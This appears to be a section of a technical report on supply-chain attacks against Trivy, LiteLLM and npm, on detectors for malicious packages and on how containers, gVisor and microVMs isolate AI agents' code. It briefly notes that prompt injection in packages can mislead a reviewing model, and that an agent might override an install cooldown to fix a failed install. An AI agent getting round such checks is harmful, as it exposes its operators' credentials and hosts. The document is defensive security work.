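Most of the times below come from GCVE's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), a copy of Trivy's own advisory.

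| Time in March 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 March, about 17:43 | An attacker starts a malicious release of Trivy and begins moving the tags of two GitHub Actions to malicious code |
| 19 March, 18:22 | The malicious release, Trivy 0.69.4, becomes available |
| 19 March, about 21:42 | The release is gone, after just over three hours |
| 19 March, about 21:44 | The smaller action, setup-trivy, is safe again after about four hours |
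| 20 March, about 05:40 | The main action, trivy-action, is safe again after about 12 hours |
| 21 March | GitLab's advisory database lists the malicious release |
| 22 March, 15:43 | The attacker uploads malicious Trivy images, 0.69.5 and 0.69.6, to Docker Hub |
| 23 March, about 01:40 | The images are gone, after about ten hours |
| 24 March, 10:39 | The first malicious LiteLLM release appears on PyPI |
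| 27 March | Malicious releases of Telnyx, a telephone software library, appear on PyPI |

The attack stemmed from an earlier break-in, which Trivy's maintainers disclosed on 1 March. They then replaced their credentials but didn't revoke all the old ones at the same time. The attacker may have used an old one that still worked to steal the new ones.

The malicious code in trivy-action collected credentials from the build machine and then let the normal scan run. A team could therefore have received a normal scan report from a build whose credentials had just been stolen.

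GitLab's *GHSA-69fq-xp46-6x23* (2026) appeared more than a day after Trivy 0.69.4 became unavailable. The advisory could still help a team find leftover copies, and it lists an older version, 0.69.3, as the fix. The text of GCVE's copy of the Trivy advisory describes the two later Docker images, but its machine-readable list of affected Trivy versions contains only 0.69.4. A scanner that relied on that list would pass both images.

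### Who was protected

Teams that selected a Trivy image by digest were safe, but those that used a tag might not have been. Burckhardt (2026), of the security company Socket, found that the "latest" tag on Docker Hub pointed to the malicious version 0.69.6.

For the GitHub Actions, the equivalent of a digest is a commit hash, which identifies one exact state of the code. Pinning trivy-action to a hash protected a team only if the commit was from 9 April 2025 or later. Earlier versions loaded setup-trivy by its tag, so a team that had pinned trivy-action correctly could still run malicious code from setup-trivy.

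The attacker moved 76 of trivy-action's 77 tags, all except 0.35.0. The maintainers had turned on GitHub's immutable releases on 4 March, just before publishing that version, and this feature prevents anyone from moving a release's tag or replacing its files. It also protected Trivy 0.69.3. Immutable releases didn't stop the attacker from publishing a new version, so anyone who automatically took the latest release was still exposed.

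### From Trivy to LiteLLM

LiteLLM ran Trivy in its automated builds. In *Security Update* (2026), LiteLLM's maintainers say they believe the attack started there, with stolen credentials that let the attacker upload packages directly to PyPI. The attacker published version 1.82.7, which had malicious code in LiteLLM's proxy server, and version 1.82.8, which also added a file that Python runs whenever it starts. With that file, the malicious code could run even if a program didn't use LiteLLM.

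Users downloaded the two LiteLLM versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI received the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and quarantined the package 2 hours 32 minutes after the upload. LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is more likely to be right because it runs the registry and gives a time for each step.

People, not a scanner, reported the malicious code. PyPI received 13 reports from users, including one from Callum McMahon, who used Anthropic's Claude to investigate, as Willison (2026) describes. Claude downloaded a fresh copy in an isolated container and confirmed that it contained the malicious file. For Telnyx, reports from a group of trusted reporters triggered an automatic quarantine after 3 hours 42 minutes.

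PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations took the latest version instead of a pinned one. LiteLLM's official Docker image was safe because it pinned its dependencies. But a project that didn't list LiteLLM as a dependency could still get the malicious version through an agent framework or tool server that did. An agent that installed such a framework during the attack could have exposed every key in its sandbox, and deleting the sandbox afterwards would not have made those keys safe.

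The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign* (2026) lists other victims of the same group, including tools from Checkmarx, another maker of security scanners. Scanners are attractive targets because they often run in builds that contain valuable credentials. A scanning job should therefore have no publishing credentials.

### Worms on npm

A package worm spreads by stealing publishing credentials. When an infected package runs on a developer's machine, the worm searches for tokens that can publish to npm, the main JavaScript registry. It uses them to release infected versions of that developer's packages, which can then infect other developers who install them.

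The best-known examples are the two Shai-Hulud attacks of September and November 2025. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) counts more than 1,300 compromised packages across those two attacks and s1ngularity, an attack on the Nx build tool in August 2025. In March 2026, Socket reported another worm, CanisterWorm, in at least 29 npm packages. Singapore's agency includes it in the campaign that hit Trivy.

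Detection times are clearest for attacks on a single project. The s1ngularity packages were live for about four hours, and shutting out the attacker took another hour. On 31 March 2026, an attacker hijacked axios, a JavaScript library with more than 100 million downloads a week, and the malicious versions were live for about three hours before they were discovered. A worm is harder to stop because removing an infected package doesn't revoke the tokens it has already stolen.

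Many npm attacks start with an install script, a command that npm runs automatically when it installs a package. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that 72% of malicious packages abused install scripts, and cites research in which only 2.2% of all npm packages had one. Turning these scripts off with npm's `--ignore-scripts` option is therefore a practical defence for a sandbox, although a few packages won't install properly. It doesn't stop malicious code that runs when the agent uses the package.

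### Package names that models invent

Spracklen and colleagues (USENIX Security, 2025) measured how often language models name packages that don't exist. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The models produced 205,474 different names of nonexistent packages.

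Newer models have improved less than might be expected. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages they named didn't exist. The best model in the older study also had a rate of 3.6%. The main change is that the only open-weight model of the five, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the commercial models, with a rate of 4.8%. All five did worse in Python than in JavaScript.

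These models had no tools, so they couldn't check whether a package existed. An agent that tries to install a package under an unregistered name gets an error and can look for the right name. The risk comes from names that somebody has registered. Of the 2,282 names that the models invented, 25 had an owner about six months later. At least one of those packages contained malware, but Churilov didn't inspect most of them. All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several companies' models.

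Churilov's percentages exclude wrong names that already belonged to a package when the model produced them, which may be more dangerous. The models suggested at least 23 names previously used for malware. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names that small local models invented already belonged to low-quality or look-alike packages on PyPI. Checking that a package exists is therefore not enough. A team could let the agent install packages listed in the lock file without approval and require approval for any other package the project has never used.

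### Lists of known malicious packages

The simplest defence is to block packages already identified as malicious. The security blogger msuiche counted about 226,000 records of malicious npm and PyPI packages in the OSV database in May 2026. Blocking these packages stops an agent from installing old malware from a cache or mirror, or a new package whose name was previously used for malware.

These copies can last a long time. The Go programming language keeps published modules in a shared cache so that builds stay reproducible. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) warns that the cache can keep serving a malicious module after its source repository is gone.

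A list of known malicious packages can't detect an attack that nobody has discovered yet, and it may contain mistakes. Guo and colleagues collected 7,787 npm package versions that research datasets or security advisories had labelled malicious. Three experts reviewed them and rejected 1,367, or 17.6%, as false positives. A block should match the version as well as the name, because other releases of the same package may be safe. OSV's record for LiteLLM includes an analysis of a later release, 1.107.0, that found no malicious behaviour.

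### How well do detection tools work?

To find malware that nobody has reported, a tool has to examine the package itself. Guo and colleagues tested 11 such tools on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless npm packages. The results below cover the main approaches, with false alarm rates calculated from the study's published precision and recall.

| Tool | Method | Malicious packages found | Harmless packages flagged |
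|---|---|---|---|
| GuardDog | Static rules | 89.9% | 2.5% |
| OSSGadget | Static rules | 91.6% | 79% |
| GENIE | Static rules | 46.1% | 0.1% |
| SAP, decision tree | Machine learning | 65.6% | 0.1% |
| Packj, with tracing | Running the package | 95.5% | 64% |
| SocketAI | Language model | 44.4% | 0.7% |
| IntelGuard | Language model with known examples | 93.8% | 1.5% |

Somebody had already caught all the malicious packages in this test, so detection rates may be lower for malware that is better hidden. The experts also used GuardDog and OSSGadget to find the suspicious code they reviewed, which could favour those two tools. However, the harmless packages were popular ones, which tend to cause more false alarms than others.

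Even a scanner with a low false alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms, because harmless packages greatly outnumber malicious ones. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) estimates that PyPI has about 73 harmless packages for every malicious one. In 7,400 packages with that mix, GuardDog would find 90 of the 100 malicious packages and wrongly flag about 180 harmless ones, so only a third of its alerts would be correct. The share of correct alerts would be lower for an agent that mostly requests well-known packages, because those are less often malicious.

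### Static rules

Static tools read a package without running it. They have difficulty telling malicious programs from harmless ones because both use the same functions. A build tool and a credential stealer may both run a shell command or connect to a server.

OSSGadget searches for suspicious patterns and flags most harmless packages too, partly because it matches words such as "curl" in documentation. GENIE needs much stronger evidence to flag a package. One of its rules applies only when at least three kinds of system information reach the same web connection, so it misses simpler data theft. GuardDog falls between these extremes. It traces whether sensitive data can reach the network and ignores some install scripts known to be harmless.

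Two of the 22 rules in the GuardDog scanner produced more than 90% of its detections. These rules flag abused install scripts and suspicious web addresses, so an attack that uses neither is much more likely to go undetected. GuardDog found only 7% of the malicious packages that build and run new code while the program is running.

Tools trained on old malware can also become outdated. SAP's decision tree found 87% of the malicious packages from 2021 but only 39% of those from 2023. Detection fell because attackers' code had become shorter and simpler, which made it look more like ordinary software, not because attackers had become better at hiding it.

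Any inspection covers only the code that exists at the time. In January 2026, researchers at the company SafeDep demonstrated this with an agent skill, a package of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. As *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) explains, the skill's script named a dependency without fixing its version. The dependency could be harmless or missing during the review, and an attacker could publish a malicious version later. The script would install that version on its next run, even though the skill itself had not changed. Pinning the dependency would prevent this.

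### Running the package under observation

A dynamic tool installs or runs the package in an isolated environment and records what it does, such as the files it opens and the servers it contacts. This may reveal malicious behavior in code that looks harmless when read.

Packj's tracing mode found 95.5% of the malicious packages, but it also flagged 4,656 of the 7,288 harmless ones. Many legitimate packages download files or start other programs, so these actions alone aren't enough to tell whether a package is malicious. Packj took about 18 seconds per package, compared with 2.6 seconds for GuardDog.

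Malware can also do nothing harmful during the test. It may check whether it is in an analysis environment, wait for a later date, or act only when it finds a certain kind of credential. The results should be more useful if the test environment resembles the agent's real sandbox, with fake keys in place of real ones. A package that reads a fake cloud key during installation and then contacts an unknown server deserves attention even if its code looks harmless.

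### Review by a language model

A language model can consider whether a package's behaviour fits its stated purpose. How much this helps depends heavily on the information the model receives. SocketAI and IntelGuard used the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, but SocketAI found 44% of the malicious packages and IntelGuard found 94%. (Guo and colleagues had to rebuild SocketAI from a published description, so its score may be too low.)

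SocketAI prompts the model to judge the code and then challenge its own conclusions, which led the model to withdraw many correct detections. IntelGuard first retrieves similar malicious code from a collection based on more than 8,000 threat reports. *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (2026) reports that IntelGuard also found 54 previously unreported malicious packages. It flagged one on 19 September 2025, and PyPI removed the package three days later.

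Ryan and colleagues tested 13 models on Python packages and found that most caught the majority of the malicious ones but often flagged harmless ones. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of malware found with the share of alerts that are correct, ranged from 0.40 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. The test included only 10 malicious and 93 harmless packages, so missing one malicious package could noticeably change a model's score. The researchers recommend using models to select packages for human review. Current models are considerably stronger than GPT-4.1 mini and most of those in this test, so both studies probably understate what a careful review by a model can now achieve.

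Malicious code is harder to detect when it is hidden or scrambled. In a small trial, Semgrep's *Your Window of Exposure is the Attacker's Window of Opportunity* found that Claude quickly recognised the readable malicious code from the Nx attack, but that success depended on the code. A package could also contain text meant to mislead the model, as in the prompt injections described earlier, so the reviewing model should have no credentials.

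Combining tools can reduce cost and false alarms. Guo and colleagues suggest screening every package with GuardDog and sending only the flagged ones to a language model. As an indication of what to expect, 86.3% of malicious packages and about 0.4% of harmless ones in their results were flagged by both GuardDog and IntelGuard. At those rates, the earlier example of 7,400 packages would produce about 86 correct alerts and 29 false ones. However, malware that GuardDog misses never reaches the model.

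### Checking how a release was published

A hijacked release's publication records may differ from those of the project's normal releases. If earlier versions came from an automated build with a signed record of its origin, a version uploaded by hand looks suspicious. Since November 2025, pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, has had an optional rule that rejects a version with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier one.

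Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, tested this rule and found that it blocked the latest version of 1.6% of popular packages and 7.6% of recently updated ones, mostly because maintainers had published backported fixes by hand. A single security fix caused 14 of the 16 failures among the popular packages.

The rule can help only if an earlier version had stronger evidence, which was true of just 17.5% of the attacked packages. Attackers could have gotten 15 of the 17 flagged malicious releases past the rule by using access they already had to add evidence. In the Trivy attack, the malicious version went through the project's own release system, so this kind of check might have found nothing unusual.

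### Waiting before accepting a release

Registries remove many hijacked releases within hours, so a team can avoid those releases by refusing any version less than a few days old. This delay, often called a cooldown, doesn't require judging the code and works even if the team's own tools would have missed the attack.

Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials and involved 41 malicious releases. A one-day delay would have kept out 36 of those releases. *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes an earlier review of ten attacks, eight of which lasted less than a week. Both samples include only discovered attacks, and attacks discovered quickly are probably easier to document.

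Some malware lasts much longer. The PyPI package fabrice, a look-alike of the popular tool fabric, stole cloud keys from March 2021 until November 2024 (listed in the references of *CHASE*, 2026). No practical delay would have stopped it, so cooldowns work much better against hijacked releases of popular projects than against obscure look-alikes. Datadog also expects some attackers to make their code wait until the usual delay has passed.

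Most popular installers can now delay new releases, but use of this feature is still limited. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that use Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates. Only 135 adopted its delay setting between July 2025 and April 2026, and the most common choice was seven days. Since version 11, pnpm has had a one-day delay by default, but the default still accepts a newer release if no older one fits the requested version range.

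Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that people who wait to install new releases depend on others to install the malware first. The LiteLLM case partly supports this, because user reports led to the quarantine. But security researchers also scan new packages without waiting for a victim, so they would still detect malware if everyone waited, though some attacks might take longer to find.

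The more practical drawback of delaying updates is that security fixes also arrive later, at a time when attackers are exploiting published flaws faster. Dependabot skips its delay for security updates by default. A team that makes the same exception should require a published advisory for the flaw, since an attacker can describe any release as an urgent fix.

An agent can also override the delay. According to PyPI's guidance, one command-line option makes pip accept a package published the same day, and an agent trying to fix a failed installation might well use it. The team's package mirror should therefore enforce the delay from outside the sandbox, and the sandbox should have no direct route to PyPI.

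## How do containers, userspace kernels and microVMs hold hostile code?

If a malicious package gets past the package mirror, or an archive exploits a flaw in a library, the attacker's code runs inside the sandbox, and the isolation engine must keep it away from the host. Containers, gVisor and Firecracker microVMs differ mainly in which program handles the sandbox's system calls. In an ordinary container, the host's kernel handles them, so a single kernel flaw can be enough for an escape. gVisor and microVMs put other software between the sandbox and the host kernel, which makes most of that kernel's flaws much harder to reach.

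### Opening a file in an ordinary container

Suppose the tests in the Python job open an archive, `tests/sample.zip`. Python makes the `openat` system call with the file's path, and the processor switches from running Python to running the host's kernel. runc is not involved, because it finished its work when it started the container.

The kernel first checks each system call against the container's seccomp filter, a set of rules about which calls a process may make. The filter can check the call and some of its arguments, but it can't read a file path, so it can't allow one file and block another. Docker's standard filter is fairly permissive, and in version 29.5.2 it allows 361 calls unconditionally, by Andronchik and Lokhmakov's count.

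Next, the kernel looks up the path in the container's mount namespace. A namespace gives a group of processes its own view of one kind of resource, such as files, network connections or other processes. This one contains the file tree from the image and any directories the platform has shared. The host's other files have no path in it, so Python can't open them.

The kernel then checks permissions. An ordinary user can open only the files that their owners allow, but root can bypass many of these rules because it holds capabilities, which are separate privileges such as ignoring file permissions or mounting a disk. A platform can remove the capabilities a container doesn't need. AppArmor, a kernel security module, can further restrict a program to a list of allowed files and operations. Some Linux distributions use SELinux for the same purpose.

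A user namespace maps root in a container to an unprivileged user outside it, so a process that escapes has only that user's privileges. In an example from Docker, root in one container is user 100000 outside it, and root in a second container is user 165536. Without user namespaces, root in the container is also root outside it.

When Python reads the archive, the kernel counts the memory Python uses against the limit set by the container's cgroup, which also limits processor time and the number of processes.

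The host kernel performs all these checks. A flaw in its code for file systems, namespaces or memory can let a process bypass them all, exposing the host and every other container on it.

### The same file in gVisor

gVisor intercepts Python's `openat` call and passes it to the Sentry, its userspace kernel, so the host kernel never carries it out. The Sentry looks up the path and checks permissions with its own Go code. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, this separate implementation is unlikely to have the same flaws as the host kernel, which is mostly written in C.

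The archive is still on the host's disk, so something has to open it there. gVisor (2019) describes an original design in which the Sentry couldn't open any files. A helper process, the Gofer, opened each file and sent back a descriptor, a number the Sentry could use to read it. These exchanges were slow, so gVisor (2023) introduced directfs, now the default, which lets the Sentry itself open files in the container's file system.

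Either way, the host kernel receives a request that the Sentry has written, not the one from Python. An attacker who finds a flaw in the Sentry gains its access, including to the container's files and a short list of host system calls. To take over the host, the attacker would normally also need a flaw in the kernel code that handles one of those calls. A team can turn directfs off so that a compromised Sentry can't open files, but this slows file access.

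### The same file in a Firecracker microVM

A Firecracker microVM has its own Linux kernel, called the guest kernel, which handles the `openat` call from start to finish. It does the same path lookup and permission checks as the host kernel did for the container, and it may well have the same flaws. But an attacker who exploits a flaw in the guest kernel gains control only of the virtual machine.

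The host becomes involved if the archive isn't already in the guest's memory and the guest kernel has to read it from its virtual disk. Firecracker, an ordinary process on the host, receives the request and reads the blocks from the file that holds the disk's contents. The host kernel handles this as a read from part of one large file, without any information about `sample.zip`.

To escape a Firecracker microVM, an attacker has to find a flaw in Firecracker's virtual devices or in KVM, the part of the host kernel that runs virtual machines. A flaw in Firecracker gives the attacker control of a process with very few permissions, whereas a flaw in KVM is in the host kernel itself. gVisor's developers point out that the host kernel's code for virtual devices can be more complex than a simple system call, so hardware virtualisation alone doesn't make a sandbox safer. This is fair, though they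 have an interest in the comparison.

### One kernel flaw in three designs

In April 2026, a flaw known as Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) tested these differences. It let an unprivileged process alter the kernel's in-memory copies of files, including programs that run as root. All containers on a machine share those copies.

Daytona, which runs sandboxes for AI agents, was exposed to the flaw because its hosted service used Sysbox, a modified version of runc, and some of its machines had a vulnerable kernel. Daytona's *Security Update* (2026) explains that code in a sandbox could have changed cached files visible to other customers' sandboxes on the same machine. The company found no escape to the host in its tests and no sign of an attack in its logs. It stopped accepting new customers until it had fixed all the affected machines, which it did within 12 hours of the flaw's disclosure.

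E2B runs each sandbox in a Firecracker microVM, so a sandbox that exploited Copy Fail could have altered only its own kernel's memory. E2B's kernels also lacked the flawed component, because the company builds small kernels without features that agents don't need (Srnka, 2026, *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431). Here's why*). Srnka is E2B's head of engineering, but the independent analysis by Andronchik and Lokhmakov also concludes that microVMs in general confine the exploit to the sandbox's own kernel. They add that gVisor was largely unaffected, because the Sentry doesn't pass calls to the flawed component to the host.

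### Sandboxes around a single process

Many coding agents use a sandbox lighter than a container. Prasakis lists the built-in sandboxes of Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Grok Build among those that rely on the operating system's controls or a programming language's runtime. On Linux, these controls include Landlock, a kernel feature that lets a program restrict its own access to files and network ports. The macOS counterpart is Seatbelt.

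Sandlock, by Wang and Zheng, combines Landlock with seccomp and needs neither an image nor root access. If the agent's test opens `sample.zip`, Landlock checks in the kernel whether the policy covers that path. A supervisor process handles decisions that depend on what the program is doing, such as which web address it may contact. Sandlock can also remove network access after installation, before the tests begin, or hold back file changes until somebody approves them.

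These features defend well against mistakes and simple theft. However, the program still uses the host's kernel, and Wang and Zheng exclude kernel vulnerabilities from their threat model. Sandlock's memory limit is also weaker than a cgroup against code that tries to exhaust the host's memory.

### A comparison of five products

In May 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov published measurements of five sandbox products, all run with default settings on the same physical server. Three use microVMs: arrakis (built on Cloud Hypervisor), e2b (on Firecracker) and microsandbox (on libkrun). The other two are gVisor and the self-hosted version of Daytona, which used runc. The study assumes that one organisation runs untrusted code on its own machines.

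For the first measurement, the researchers loaded two large Python libraries, pandas and NumPy, 100 times in each product and recorded the resulting host system calls. They also read each engine's seccomp filter, which limits the calls the engine can make. Then they checked whether code inside each sandbox could reach 14 kernel features with a history of serious flaws, including io_uring, a fast way to read and write files.

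| Product | Different host calls made | Calls the filter allows | Risky features reachable, of 14 | Host details leaked, of 28 checks | Hardening layers on, of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis | 8 | Unknown | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| e2b | 13 | 55 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| microsandbox | 25 | No filter | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| gVisor | 41 | 84 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Daytona | 62 | No filter | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The first column fits the three designs. The microVMs' guest kernels handled nearly everything, and Firecracker made the same 13 kinds of host call whether the sandbox loaded pandas or just printed a word. Daytona's 62 were the workload's own calls, made directly to the host kernel. arrakis does have a filter, on 32 of its engine's 33 threads, but the researchers couldn't read its contents.

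Code in Daytona could read the host's kernel version, which would help an attacker choose which known flaws to try, and the serial numbers of the host's disks, which would let an attacker recognise the same machine later. One of Daytona's ten leaks, a list of disk partitions, was absent in an earlier run. gVisor revealed the host's total memory and the product name in its firmware. On a rented server, that name can identify the cloud provider. arrakis revealed the processor model, but a setting can hide it.

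The hardening layers were seccomp, AppArmor, SELinux, user namespaces, reduced capabilities, a limit on the number of processes, and `no_new_privs`, which stops a program from gaining privileges when it starts another. The researchers couldn't test SELinux because the server used AppArmor instead.

Counting these layers doesn't compare the designs fairly. gVisor relies on its four to confine the Sentry, so they are central to its protection, while a microVM has them in addition to its hardware boundary. The researchers therefore also counted the layers that an operator can't add without changing the product's source code. They found none for the three microVM products, one for gVisor (AppArmor) and five for Daytona. They based this second count on the source code and didn't test whether each product still runs with the extra layers. User namespaces, for example, may stop a microVM engine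 from using KVM.

### Why exposure is not exploitability

These figures measure how much code an attacker can reach, not how many usable flaws that code contains. A fully patched kernel may have no known flaw in io_uring even if a sandbox can reach it, and a very small interface can still contain a serious flaw. Firecracker has the shortest filter in the study, yet both of its vulnerabilities from the previous two years could affect the host.

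Another problem with the count of risky features is that it doesn't always refer to the same kernel. microsandbox and Daytona both score 11, but their risks differ. A flaw in one of those features would be in the host's kernel in Daytona but in the guest's kernel in microsandbox, where an attacker would still have to get out of the virtual machine.

For the same reason, the study's explanation for E2B's low score of 7 is doubtful. It credits Firecracker's filter, which limits the system calls Firecracker can make to the host but doesn't affect those a program can make to the guest kernel. E2B's stripped-down guest kernel and its restrictions on ordinary users are more likely reasons.

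The score of 12 for arrakis includes a feature that does affect the host's security. Programs in the sandbox could open KVM's control device, and three harmless queries confirmed that it worked. The researchers concluded that a program could start another virtual machine inside the first one, though they didn't try it. Nested virtualisation lets programs in the sandbox reach more of the host's KVM code, and few coding tasks need it. Operators can remove this extra exposure by turning the feature off.

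### Why the study has no overall ranking

Andronchik and Lokhmakov do not combine their results into one score, because an organisation that worries most about an escape should weigh them differently from one that mainly needs quick patches. No product did well on every measure. The study also covers how often flaws appear in each engine and how quickly fixes reach users, and some products with strong isolation did badly on those measures.

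The study's threat model also limits its results because it excludes hardware side channels, in which one program infers another's secrets from effects such as timing on a shared processor. A company that runs strangers' code side by side has to consider these attacks too, and gVisor doesn't generally protect against them.

The study reasonably declines to give a total score, but its evidence supports a partial ranking. For code that may be hostile, gVisor or a microVM is a better choice than an ordinary container because it makes the host kernel's flaws harder to reach. The study can't determine which of the two is safer. All its figures are for default settings in May 2026, so a newer version or a different configuration could change them.

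### How privileged mode undoes a container

Daytona's poor results came partly from one line of source code that started every sandbox in its self-hosted version in Docker's privileged mode. Users had no setting to turn this off. Privileged mode gives a container all of root's capabilities and access to the host's devices, and it turns off Docker's seccomp filter and AppArmor profile. In Daytona, it also ruled out user namespaces and `no_new_privs`. The underlying engine, runc, supports all these protections, so the weakness was in Daytona itself.

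The table overstates Daytona's hardening by listing one layer. The researchers found reduced capabilities on the process that starts the container, but privileged mode would restore the dropped capabilities to the programs that run afterwards.

Products often use privileged mode so that people can run Docker inside a container. JetBrains' *Sysbox Configuration* warns that this gives the application root access to the host machine, and recommends Sysbox instead. Docker's *How does it work?* explains that Enhanced Container Isolation uses Sysbox, which stops even privileged containers from breaking into Docker Desktop's virtual machine. Daytona's hosted service was using Sysbox in April, so the same privileged flag would have been much less dangerous there than in the self-hosted version, though Copy Fail showed that Sysbox still depends on a shared kernel.

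Outsiders can no longer check the current product because Daytona (2026) closed its production code in June, arguing that AI had made it too easy for attackers to search public code for flaws. The old repository remains public, but the company no longer updates it, so anyone still running that version should look for the privileged setting and assume that nobody else will fix it. Daytona's current documentation describes two kinds of sandbox, containers and full virtual machines, and states that code running as root in a container doesn't affect the host. Customers who run hostile code should choose the virtual machine.

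### Settings for a container

Some teams have to use ordinary containers, for example because their platform offers nothing else. The settings below make an escape harder and limit the damage if one happens. Most correspond to layers in the five-product study, and the rest are common practice.

| Setting | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| No privileged mode | Direct access to the host's devices, with the main filters off |
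| An ordinary user account for the agent | Changes to the sandbox's system files, and attacks that need root |
| A user namespace | Root in the container acting as root on the host after an escape |
| No capabilities beyond those the task needs | Mounting disks, changing network settings and other uses of root's powers |
| `no_new_privs` | An ordinary user becoming root through a program such as `sudo` |
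| Docker's seccomp filter, or a stricter one | Access to rarely used kernel code |
| An AppArmor or SELinux profile | Access to sensitive files that ordinary permissions would allow |
| Limits on memory, processor time and processes | One sandbox using up the host's resources |
| Read-only system files, with a separate workspace | Lasting changes to the sandbox's own tools |
| No host directories except the project | Reading or changing the host's files without any escape |
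| No access to the host's Docker socket | Ordering the host to start a new, privileged container |
| Separate network and process namespaces | Reaching services meant only for the host, or interfering with its processes |

Some of these restrictions interfere with an agent's work. With `no_new_privs`, the agent can't use `sudo` to install a system package, so the image must already contain it. Dropping every capability can also break the package manager apt, although pip normally still works in a project's own Python environment.

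Starting the container in a user namespace adds protection, but letting the agent create more of them is a risk because it exposes kernel code that normally only root can use. This is one of the study's 14 risky features. The platform should create the namespace itself and use the seccomp filter to stop the agent from creating others.

Copy Fail depended on sockets that give access to the kernel's cryptography. Srnka advises container platforms to block these sockets even after patching, since almost no legitimate program uses them.

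A mistake in the platform's own code can make a sandbox unsafe even when the container is carefully configured. OSV's *CVE-2026-54319* (2026) reports that Daytona before version 0.186 didn't properly check the name of a storage volume, so a user could have other host directories, including other customers' data, mounted in a sandbox. The container's isolation would still have worked as configured. The flaw's CVSS score was only 4.2, which is another reason not to rank findings in a sandbox by that score alone.

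### What isolation costs

Stronger isolation doesn't always mean a slower start. Wang and Zheng give these approximate start-up times:

| Mechanism | Start-up time |
|---|---|
| Sandlock | 6 ms |
| Firejail or bubblewrap (process-level sandboxes) | 30 ms |
| Firecracker | 100 ms |
| gVisor | 200 ms |
| Docker without root access | 300 ms |

In the table, Firecracker appears to start faster than Docker even though it boots a whole kernel. The two figures probably don't cover the same work, because Docker prepares the image's layers and a network as well as starting a process. The table comes from Sandlock's developers, who have an interest in the result.

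These delays matter more when the platform starts sandboxes often. If an agent ran 30 commands a minute, each in a new Docker container, it would wait about nine seconds of every minute. Sandlock would reduce that to less than a fifth of a second. But if the platform starts one sandbox for the whole task, even 300 ms is negligible next to the time the model takes to run.

Memory is a bigger concern for microVMs, since each has its own kernel and often its own copy of file data that the host also stores. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's tests, the guest kernel in a default sandbox had about 480 MiB of memory available in e2b, 520 MiB in microsandbox and 18 GiB in arrakis. These figures don't measure how much memory was used, so they don't show how many sandboxes would fit on a server. A team can usually change the default.

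gVisor uses memory more efficiently, according to its *Security Model*, because the Sentry leaves many operations to the host instead of keeping its own copies. The drawback is slower performance for some programs. In the pandas test, the Sentry made about 1.3 million host calls over 100 runs, while Firecracker made about 17,000. That isn't a measure of speed, since most of the microVM's work took place out of the host's sight, but it does show how much more often gVisor turns to the host. The programs most likely to suffer are those that open many small files, such as compilers and package installers, which agents use constantly.

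In Wang and Zheng's test, Sandlock had no measurable effect on the speed of the Redis database. This is plausible for a tool that leaves most system calls to the kernel, but running a database isn't a typical job for an agent. A team should time its own builds and tests in each engine it is considering.

gVisor also has a cost in compatibility. The Sentry has to reimplement every kernel feature that programs use, and it leaves some out on purpose. A program that tries to use io_uring gets an error, and it will fail unless it has another way to read its files.

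### GPUs and nested containers

Some agents need a graphics processor (GPU), for example to train or run a model. Programs control a GPU by sending commands to its driver, a large piece of software that runs in the kernel. This is a problem for a sandbox designed to keep programs away from the host's kernel.

gVisor's solution for NVIDIA GPUs is nvproxy, which passes a sandbox's commands on to the host's driver. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) use it to run three language models on a server with eight GPUs, with every component in a gVisor sandbox. The setup works, but it makes an exception to gVisor's basic principle. A flaw in the NVIDIA driver could now be within reach of hostile code, so the driver needs prompt updates like the rest of the host. Perot and Chen also allow every category of driver function, which is convenient for a demonstration. A sandbox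 that only does calculations should need fewer.

The host can give a virtual machine a whole GPU, and the GPU's driver then runs in the guest kernel. This keeps driver flaws inside the virtual machine, but no other sandbox can use the GPU while it is assigned there. If no agent code needs the GPU directly, it is simpler to run the model in a separate service and give the sandbox only a network connection to it.

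Agents sometimes need to build or start containers. Access to the host's Docker socket would give them control of the host, and privileged mode is little better. gVisor can run Docker inside a sandbox, but Perot and Chen had to allow low-level network access that it normally blocks. They also gave the container all capabilities, which apply only within gVisor and give no power over the host. They created a separate gVisor configuration for that sandbox but gave their main one the same network settings, which loosened the rules for the other sandboxes too. Outside a demonstration, a team should loosen these rules only for the sandbox that runs Docker. Docker Compose still couldn't find its containers by name, so Perot and Chen had to enter fixed network addresses.

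A microVM can run Docker more easily, since Docker can use the guest's kernel as if it were on a separate computer. Docker's own sandboxes for coding agents give each agent a microVM with a Docker Engine inside it. By default, they share the current project directory with the host, so the agent can still damage the files in it.

Many cloud servers are already virtual machines, and a microVM can run inside one only if the cloud provider supports nested virtualisation. Kubernetes recommends gVisor for strong isolation on machines without that support.

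## How are flaws in the isolation layer found and patched?

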